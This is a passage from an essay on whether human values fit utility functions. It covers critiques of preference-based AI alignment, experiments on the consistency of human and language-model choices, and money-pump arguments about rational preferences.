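In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it tells us that one option comes before another but not why. "Thick" concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, both describe a thing and evaluate it. The paper suggests a three-stage model of decisions. For example, a person might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a richer country without political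 freedom. She first evaluates each country for freedom and for security. She then weighs these values against each other as far as she can, which may leave the two countries unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever preferences she has.

One could defend utility functions by describing the options in more detail. If we replace "village" with "village where her mother lives", the two people's numbers will differ. But we have to know their reasons to decide which details to include. A utility function could also take thick concepts as inputs, so that an act's score depended on how honest and helpful it was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes people can always weigh honesty against helpfulness, and that the result doesn't show why they weighed them as they did. They also point out that judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with everything known in its field.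 That makes the inputs harder to calculate, but it isn't a reason to reject a utility function once we have them.

Some of the difficulties are specific to the reward functions used to train AI systems. A standard reward function scores each moment, and developers train the system to maximise the total. If the description of the present moment doesn't include a promise that someone made last week, the function can't give a higher score for keeping it. A utility function over whole histories can, so the objection is weaker against utility functions in general.

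Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to institutions. If someone puts career before relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A recommendation system that learns from her clicks may treat compulsive scrolling as a wish for friendship. Like Bernheim and Rangel, they hold that choices alone can't show which choices to discard as suspect. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people value things and how their values support one another. An assistant using such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

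They admit that these models are still mostly theoretical. They also want the models to separate legitimate values from passing tastes and addictions, which again raises Harsanyi's question about who gets to judge. Part of their answer is that people would, on reflection, endorse some changes in their values and not others, but this is close to the informed preferences that preferencists already use.

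### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. They describe it as a cluster of four theses:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
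- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves several people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Someone could accept the third thesis and reject the second, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that most approaches assume at least two of the four. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, with two people assessing each. They found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation in some form.

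The sample makes high figures for preferences and utility maximisation likely, because it came from papers that cited four influential papers on training AI systems from human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the system to score highly on it, so utility maximisation is built in. The assessors agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper used preferences and whether it used utility maximisation. They agreed only a little over half the time on whether its view of values was thin or thick, so the finding that only 3% of papers took a thick view is much less reliable.

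Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role rather than aim to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job would follow the standards of that job. A tutoring system, for example, might refuse to write a pupil's essay even if the pupil would prefer that it did. A preference utilitarian could accept such norms as a practical way of satisfying preferences overall, much as Harsanyi used the sum of individual utilities to choose general rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, hold that the norms get their authority from people's agreement to them.

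Wang objects that role norms can be incommensurable too. A system that allocates donated livers should both save lives and give patients in different regions fair access. Sending livers longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it takes more time and puts the organs at greater risk. The role requires the system to care about both aims but may not determine how to weigh them. So role norms won't always produce a ranking, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't expect them to. A role can also include a procedure for hard cases, such as asking the patient or referring the decision to a committee.

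To follow such a procedure, a system has to recognise hard cases, and Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't. If an agent combines its objectives into one weighted score, it always finds one option better or the two equal. It could instead list every option that it can't improve in one respect without making it worse in another. But that list could include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, because the cake tastes better, and nobody would find that choice hard. Wang accepts that the argument may not apply directly to language models, which can describe a choice as hard, but thinks they are playing the part of a decision-maker rather than weighing objectives of their own.

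Wang's proposal resembles the model of Dubra and colleagues. An agent would contain several reward functions with slightly different weights, and would treat a choice as hard when the functions ranked the options differently. It could then ask a person or pick at random, but a self-driving car can't ask its passenger about every such choice. Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving the choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. If Sartre's student resolves his choice, he also changes what kind of person he is. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way, and that building an agent that could do so might be dangerous.

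### Judging institutions by opportunities

To avoid the problem, Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, has proposed that economists judge institutions by the opportunities they give people rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. He argued for this in a 2004 paper on what he called the opportunity criterion, and later in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). A person has more opportunity if she keeps all her old options and gains new ones. Even if she wants different things on different days, it is good for her to be able to get what she wants each day.

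In the cafeteria, Joe has the same opportunities whether the cake or the fruit is at the front, so the criterion gives the director no reason to prefer either arrangement. If she stopped selling cake, she would know that Joe had lost an opportunity, even without knowing his true preferences. For groups, Sugden asks whether people are free to make every feasible exchange that all of them would accept. He showed that competitive markets can meet this standard even if people's preferences are inconsistent.

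But some people want fewer options. A smoker trying to quit may wish the shop near her house didn't sell cigarettes. Sugden doubts that such wishes are common, and thinks people can regard their later choices as their own even when their desires have changed. This reply is less convincing for someone like Harsanyi's addict, who goes to a doctor because he keeps giving in. The criterion also can't compare two menus if each has something the other lacks, and it gives a physician no guidance on how to treat an unconscious patient, who can't make use of any opportunity.

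### The reply that people have to choose anyway

Defenders of a single utility function can point out that people have to act even when they can't rank their options, and that their actions imply a trade-off. One rule Wang describes for allocating livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Officials who adopt it have decided how much urgency makes up for each extra mile, even if they think that lives and regional fairness have no common scale. If they judged each case separately, without numbers, they would still be making trade-offs, but the trade-offs would be harder for others to see and criticise.

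This is a good reason to state the weights in a rule that officials will apply many times, but it doesn't show that the weights were already part of anyone's values. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies for allocating livers. They identified the policies that could improve in one respect only by getting worse in another, and left policymakers to choose among them. Two reasonable committees might choose different rules without either being mistaken.

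We can infer even less from a single choice. Suppose we explain the student's choice of career with a weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second. Law then scores 3 + 3w and the clarinet scores 6 − 2w, so law scores higher if w is above 0.6. If she chooses law, we can infer at most that her weight is between 0.6 and 1. If on another day she would choose the clarinet over law with the pay rise, her weight would have to be 0.4 or less, and no single weight fits both choices. She may not have used a weight at all, since she could have tossed a coin.

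The student can also choose sensibly without ranking law and the clarinet. Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. Without a ranking she can't do the first, but either choice satisfies the second. Critics worry that a series of such choices could leave her worse off, but this is a problem with how she chooses over time, not evidence that she had a ranking all along.

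Treating an implied trade-off as a real preference can also affect other people. If the student chooses law over the clarinet, an adviser who uses the average of her two functions will record a loss of 0.5. A utilitarian who relied on that figure might then take something from someone else to compensate her, although she never preferred the clarinet.

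## Do people's choices and statements fit a utility function?

How much people's preferences need correcting is partly an empirical question. If most people chose almost as if they had a consistent utility function, a preference utilitarian could treat the exceptions as mistakes. Researchers have looked for such a function in people's spending, gambles and survey answers, and recently in the answers that language models give on people's behalf.

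### Choices from a budget

Suppose a woman buys fruit on two days. On Monday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys four apples and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and four pears.

| | 4 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 4 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| Tuesday | £8 | £10 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had £2 left for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer Monday's bundle to Tuesday's. But the same reasoning applied to Tuesday implies she prefers Tuesday's bundle. No utility function fits both purchases, because each bundle would need a higher number than the other.

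Contradictions can also involve more than two purchases. In a longer chain, each bundle was affordable when a shopper bought the one before it, and the first bundle was cheaper than the last on the day she bought the last. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases contain no such chain of any length, there is a utility function that fits all of them and on which more is always better.

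Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly a person fails the test. Suppose we count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a given fraction of what she spent. At a fraction of 0.9, we treat her daily budget as £9, so she could still have bought the other bundle with money to spare. At 0.8, her budget is £8, which is just enough to buy it, and the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest fraction at which a person's choices are consistent, so hers is 0.8. Someone who passes the test scores 1.

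Economists often describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that spending is wasteful only if the person could have reached some goal for less money, and that goal can't be utility if no utility function fits her choices. The fruit buyer could have bought the same two bundles for £16 instead of £20 by swapping days, which does save 20%. But in Echenique's example, a buyer with the same score could have saved 35% that way. The index also doesn't measure how often someone contradicts herself. He imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on one of them nine times out of ten while Bob alternates, yet both score 0.8.

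In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used the test on 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, with an exchange rate between them that varied from round to round. A computer then picked one account, each with a 50% chance, and the participant kept only the points in that account. At the end, the participant was paid for one randomly chosen round, at four points to the euro.

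The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues found that 22.8% of people had no violations at all, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, which some economists treat as close enough to consistent. They also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659 and all failed the test. Real people were much more consistent than the random choosers, but more than three quarters of them made choices that no utility function fits exactly.

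Younger, richer and better-educated people had higher scores. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, Choi and colleagues found that those whose money manager scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. They took this as evidence that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, many of the inconsistencies are mistakes rather than unusual tastes.

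But a high score does not guarantee good decisions. Someone who always put every point in the same account would score 1, even in rounds when the other account offered more points for the same chance of winning. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. This should not change the score of someone who cares only about the money, since both accounts were equally likely to pay. With the mirrored choices included, the average score fell to 0.733.

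It is also unclear whether people who choose consistently in one setting do so in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, ran a similar experiment with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and applied the same test to two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Average scores were almost the same in the experiment (0.941) and the shop (0.946), but people who were consistent in one were no more likely to be consistent in the other. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their consistency scores on these tasks were somewhat correlated (0.25 to 0.41).

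The supermarket score is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues found that shoppers did much better than simulated shoppers who split their spending at random. But when they shuffled each shopper's own monthly splits between meat and vegetables among the months, only 23% of shoppers were clearly more consistent than their shuffled versions, compared with 77% in the experiment. Some of this may have little to do with bad decisions, since purchases varied with the season and with discounts. For example, a shopper who wants stew in January and salad in July may fail the test without having made a mistake.

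Passing the test doesn't show that people have a utility function in mind, either. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many people whose choices fit one are following simple rules of thumb. An adviser could use the function to predict what they will do in similar situations, but would have less reason to trust it where the rule of thumb doesn't apply.

### Choices between gambles

Afriat's test requires only that a person's choices fit a ranking of bundles. Expected utility theory also requires preferences to satisfy the independence axiom, which a person could violate even while ranking every gamble in a complete and transitive order.

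The two choices that Savage made and then corrected came from a problem that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. We can see the conflict in them by giving $2.5 million a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0 and $500,000 a utility of v. Savage's choice of a guaranteed $500,000 over a 10% chance of $2.5 million with an 89% chance of $500,000 requires

v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so v > 10/11.

His choice of a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000 requires

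0.10 > 0.11v, so v < 10/11.

A related pattern is the common-ratio effect. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four fifths chose the certain 3,000. But when offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the gamble on 4,000. The second choice only divides both chances by four, which under expected utility theory should not change anyone's preference.

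The evidence for these patterns now looks more mixed, though for decades most economists regarded them as firmly established. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais pattern "fragile". It tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and in some designs the opposite pattern appears. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalysed 143 versions of the common-ratio problem, with 14,909 observations, and found that this result also depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the problem.

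The way an experimenter describes the gambles also affects people's choices. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that the Allais pattern disappeared when she split the outcomes into smaller parts, much as Savage did when he rewrote the gambles as numbered tickets. If someone's preference between the same two gambles depends on how they are written down, we would need some further reason to call one description the clear one. Without that reason, we can't conclude from Weber's result that people obey the theory once they see the choice clearly.

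Part of the common-ratio effect may just be noise. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the certain sum, as expected utility theory allows, but people sometimes choose carelessly. Dividing all the chances by four makes the difference between the options smaller, so careless choices become more common. If people take the safer option 80% of the time in the original choice and 60% of the time in the scaled-down one, 32% of them will switch from safe to risky (0.8 × 0.4) and only 12% from risky to safe (0.2 × 0.6). An experimenter would see a strong common-ratio effect even though everyone's preferences fit the theory. However, noise like this only pulls choices towards an even split. If everyone had the same preferences, it could not explain why the majority choice changed in Kahneman and Tversky's sample.

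To get round the problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked 900 people online to value the gambles instead of choosing between them (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). They found no systematic preference of the kind the common-ratio effect seemed to reveal. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that valuations are biased too, even for people who satisfy expected utility theory (*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 2026). In newer experiments covering a wider range of gambles, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues did find regular departures from expected utility, though not the ones that the leading alternative theories predict (*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, 2026). Some people probably do break the independence axiom, but the classic experiments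 are a poor guide to how many do, or in which direction.

### Answers that depend on the question

Valuing gambles and choosing between them can give opposite results even for the same person. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

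Many students chose the safer of two bets with almost equal average winnings but, when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, named a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they chose the safer bet.

Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If these prices reflect what each bet is worth to her, she should prefer the long shot. Psychologists call this inconsistency a preference reversal.

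The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that these reversals came from badly designed experiments. In 1979 they listed 13 possible explanations, including that the students had no reason to think carefully because little or no money was at stake, and ran new experiments to rule out as many as they could. People who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without real incentives and 70% of the time with them. This finding is more convincing because Grether and Plott had hoped to make the reversals go away.

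Preference reversals can occur even when people's preferences aren't circular. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Someone who prices the long shot at $5 but would rather have $4 than play it has overpriced it by her own standards. About two thirds of the reversals involved only overpriced long shots, and only about 10% involved circular choices. People probably overprice long shots because, when asked for a price in dollars, they start from the dollar prize and don't adjust enough for the small chance of winning it. Such a person's choices may be transitive, but an adviser who built her utility function from her prices would still recommend a bet that her choices imply is the wrong one.

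Surveys about public goods rely on the same kind of answer, and often there are no choices to check the answers against. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for a plan to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

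Each person in this survey answered about only one number of birds, so nobody contradicted themselves. A utility function could fit even the average answers if people cared about the first 2,000 birds and hardly at all about the other 198,000, but that is hard to believe. Kahneman suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how bad they feel about it. Others have suggested that people are paying for the satisfaction of doing their part. Either way, someone who treated the answers as measures of how much people want each outcome, and added them up, would conclude that saving 2,000 birds was nearly as good as saving 200,000.

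The survey may also have encouraged people to ignore the number of birds by describing them as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, which all sound small. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys and found that in most of them people offered more money for larger benefits. But even if payments rise a little with scale, they may rise much less than people would think right if they saw all three plans side by side. Someone who saw all three would probably name larger sums for more birds, though her first answer might well influence the others.

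### Noise and circular choices

Circular choices would be worse for a utility function than bad pricing, since no ranking fits them at all. In 1969 Tversky tried to produce them with five gambles:

| Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 |
| 10/24 | $4.25 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the list, where the difference in chances was obvious. Their preferences would then form a circle. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of choosing this way and had them make each choice 20 times. Most of the eight had circular preferences more often than not.

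Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that what a person chooses more often than not is the wrong test of whether her preferences are consistent. For example, a person might rank three options ABC on a third of days, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. Her preferences are consistent on any one day, but over many days she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A researcher who looked only at majorities would wrongly conclude that her preferences are circular.

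They proposed a stricter requirement. If a person chooses according to some transitive ranking each time, then for any three options, the share of choices of A over B plus the share of B over C can exceed the share of A over C by at most 1. The person above just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each would fail, at 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. By this standard, they found very little evidence against transitivity in either Tversky's data or a new experiment. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) sums up the literature in the same way, and adds that intransitive judgements mostly involve options that people value about equally.

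Even without noise, people's choices may not fit a utility function if they can't detect small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A man who can't taste one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but he may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the last one. His indifference then isn't transitive, so no utility function fits it exactly. A function that ranked the cups but treated very small gaps in utility as indifference would still describe him well.

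Regenwetter and colleagues' defence of transitivity supports a single utility function less than it may seem to. The person with three rankings has a different utility function each day. Averaging them makes all three options equal, even though she had definite preferences every day. If her choices vary because she is careless, averaging removes the errors, but if she really wants different things on different days, the average doesn't describe what she wants on any of them.

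### Whether people want to be consistent

Defenders of utility functions can say that people would correct their inconsistencies if they noticed them, as Savage did. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested this by giving students Allais's problem and written arguments for and against following the independence axiom. Most students broke the axiom before reading the arguments, and slightly more did afterwards. Many evidently understood the argument for the axiom and were not persuaded.

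Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in 2022. They first asked people which of several general rules, including standard axioms, they wanted their choices to follow, with a financial incentive to answer honestly. People then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or keep both. Most people endorsed the axioms, and many of those who had broken one changed their choices to fit it.

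The order of events may explain the difference. Slovic and Tversky's students had a specific gamble in front of them when they read about the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects said they accepted the principle before they saw the gambles, when it had no visible drawback. An axiom like independence can sound obvious in the abstract, and people may not foresee when they would want to break it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck did let people withdraw their endorsement, so we can't attribute all the revisions to the order.

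Their experiment is good evidence that some people regard some of their own violations as mistakes. Like Savage's correction, it is weaker evidence that those people had consistent preferences all along. To find out whether a stable preference lay behind the choices, we would want to know whether people reach the same ranking when they start from different problems or see the conflict described differently.

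In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three expert tests for mistakes in experiments on risky choice and found that they identified different choices as mistakes. One test is based on specific misunderstandings, another on how confident people say they are, and the third on whether people show the same behaviour in a related task where it is clearly an error. Which test is used would therefore affect the corrected preferences.

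### Language models that state values

Language models are convenient to test because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied Afriat's test to a GPT model, with 25 budget decisions in each of several areas. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts write that such studies generally find substantial consistency, along with sensitivity to context.

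In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of written outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving someone's life. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, allowing for noise. Larger models were more consistent. They rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the utility they assigned to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent preferences and that the coherence increases with scale. They also used the fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another.

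One criticism is that the models had to pick one of two outcomes. They could not answer that two lives were equally valuable, so a small bias in how a model responds to names or wording might look like a moral ranking. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which removes the effect of a simple preference for whichever outcome comes first. But combining the answers can also hide that preference. A model that always picked the first outcome would choose each outcome half the time, and a utility function that gives every outcome the same number would fit those choices perfectly. The model would appear to value all outcomes equally, even though its choices didn't depend on what the outcomes were. Abels and colleagues cite other studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the method of asking and the persona a model was told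 to adopt.

A good fit to one type of question also doesn't show that the same function would fit another type. Ford and colleagues tested this with six models that had to estimate what a user would pay. They gave the models short descriptions of what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked about the options in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a room priced at $200, and up to $380 for one priced at $250. By these estimates, the second room is the better deal by $30, because it is worth $130 more than its price and the first only $100 more. If we ask the model directly how much the second room's price would have to change to make the two deals equally good, it should answer that the price could rise by $30.

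Ford and colleagues had each model answer 300 such questions 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They sorted the questions into nine groups and looked for the utility function that best fitted each group, much as least squares reconciles conflicting answers about A, B and C. They let each flight, apartment and room have any value, and assumed only that a dollar off the price is worth a dollar. For five of the six models, no function fitted any of the groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no function fitted four of the nine.

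| Model | Average misfit, flights | Average misfit, hotels | Pairs where the two methods disagreed (of 48) | Pairs where they favoured opposite options (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

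The misfit is a percentage of the typical price. Qwen had the fewest clear disagreements but the worst fit for hotels, so having few disagreements does not mean a model is consistent. Qwen's answers may have varied too much for the test to detect more disagreements.

The disagreements were common but rarely changed the recommendation. Even for Claude Opus 4.8, the two methods clearly favoured opposite options in only one pair out of eight. As in the human preference reversals, asking for a value and asking for a comparison produced different numbers. However, Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each type of question and a small set of invented options. Their utility functions also assume that a dollar is worth the same to a user after an expensive flight as after a cheap one, which may not hold for someone with a tight budget.

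Abels and colleagues gave models 24 different personas, measured their preferences with 15 standard questionnaires, and had them play three games in which individual gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. The questionnaire results did not reliably predict what the models did in the games. But a utility function fitted to a model's choices in one game, together with an allowance for poor planning and random errors, did help predict its choices in the other two. So the models' behaviour had some stable structure that the questionnaires did not capture.

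None of these experiments shows whether the models are more or less consistent than the people they answer for. Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to the people who supply the descriptions. Such a study could also help show whether a consistent utility function lies behind human values if each person chose between the options, put a price on them and repeated both tasks on different days. The repetitions would show how much of the conflict between choices and prices was noise. The researchers could then show people their remaining conflicts, starting from the prices for some and from the choices for others, and let them say that they had no preference. If people reached the same ranking from either starting point, it would be reasonable to think that they had it all along. If the starting point made a lasting difference, the ranking would be at least partly a product of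 the procedure, and whoever designed the procedure would have influenced what people wanted.

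## Does rationality require a complete and consistent ranking?

Many people's preferences don't fit a utility function, but that is a fault only if they ought to. The best-known argument for requiring this is that a trader could get someone with inconsistent preferences to pay for something they already had.

### Going round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a professor who is negotiating a job in 1955. The dean has three contracts on his desk:

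- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She has A, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap.

| Swap | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more | $20 |
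| C for B | More prestige for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | More prestige for $500 less | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call her a money pump and conclude that her preferences are irrational, because those preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

This version of the argument assumes that she will pay a little for whatever she prefers, that her preferences stay the same throughout, and that she treats each swap as if it were the last. The first assumption is modest, since someone who wouldn't pay a penny to have B instead of C hardly prefers B, but the third is much less reasonable.

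Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and no others, and reasons backwards. If she accepts B, she will also accept the last swap and end up with A, $60 poorer. So at the second offer she is choosing between that outcome and keeping C, having paid only $20. She prefers to keep C, so she will refuse. She can therefore accept the first offer expecting to keep C for $20, which she prefers to A, and she pays the dean only once.

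In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz showed that looking ahead doesn't protect her from a more persistent exploiter. But his argument assumed that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after she had made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way to do without this assumption. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the dean announces all his offers in advance, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one:

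1. She can pay $20 to leave with A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. So at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is choosing between B and keeping A for $20, and she pays if she prefers A to B by more than $20. She knows that she could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she also knows she wouldn't refuse them all.

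She might respond by describing the outcomes more finely. Perhaps she doesn't want "A for $20 when I could have had it for nothing", even though she wants A for $20. Gustafsson objects that if any difference in description could count, no choices would ever be inconsistent. He would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. For example, someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because they think it cowardly to stay at home when they could have gone climbing, but not when they could have gone to Rome. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and the preferences are consistent. So we can't always tell whether preferences are consistent without judging what is worth caring about, which preference utilitarians had hoped to leave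 to the person.

Gustafsson also says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such a dean. He thinks people's rationality should not depend on luck, so preferences that would lead to a pointless loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He does not claim that circular preferences do much harm in practice. Armstrong's case for repairing people's values depends partly on such harm, so he would need separate evidence of it.

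### Options that a person can't rank

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that, she has a gap in her preferences by the small-improvement test. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) points out that such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life and that standard decision theory gives people who have them no advice, and it argues for revising the theory.

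Gustafsson replies that completeness is less demanding than it sounds. A person doesn't need to already have an opinion about every pair of options, as long as she would rank them if she compared them, just as a calculator can answer a sum without storing the answer beforehand. But the woman may still not rank the egg and the album, however carefully she compares them.

Chang suggested a money pump for the woman too, in 1997. The woman has the egg, and a trader offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album, so she may accept again, and she ends up with the egg and a dollar less. Unlike the professor, she never has to accept. Keeping the album would have been just as consistent with her preferences.

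Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the woman won't take it back at the cost of a dollar, so she keeps the album. He also argues that the policy never makes people act against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and they know what offers are coming and reason backwards. Suppose someone gives up A in order to choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because it is worse than A. The policy would conflict with their preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and they would have foreseen this and kept A.

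Gustafsson has a longer money pump that turns caution against people with gaps. The woman has the egg again, and the trader announces four offers, ending the meeting when she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to leave with the egg.
2. Pay $2 to leave with the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

She can't rank the egg against the album, even if one of them costs her a dollar or two, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If she refuses the third offer, she risks paying $1 for an album she could have had for nothing, and she can't get anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson concludes that she should accept the third offer. At the second offer, she therefore has to choose between keeping the egg for $2 and getting the album, and she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she risks paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, with no chance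 of getting anything she prefers to keeping the egg for $1. She should therefore accept the first offer and pay $1, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy lets her refuse every offer. By the fourth offer she has already turned down the free album, so she won't pay a dollar for it, and she keeps the egg. Gustafsson objects that a rational choice should depend only on the options still open. The free album is gone by then, and he thinks it is no more relevant than money she has already spent. If she has no preference between the egg and the album less a dollar, he doesn't see why taking the album would be irrational.

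He may be right that taking it would not be irrational. But the woman can avoid the loss as long as she is permitted to keep the egg and knows that she will. Gustafsson holds that she should pay the first dollar even if she is certain of this, because his argument makes no assumption about what she expects to do. It is hard to believe that someone who knows she will keep the egg should pay to protect herself against giving it up. The money pump against the professor is stronger, because she can't refuse every offer without acting against a preference she has at the time.

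### The dispute over coherence theorems

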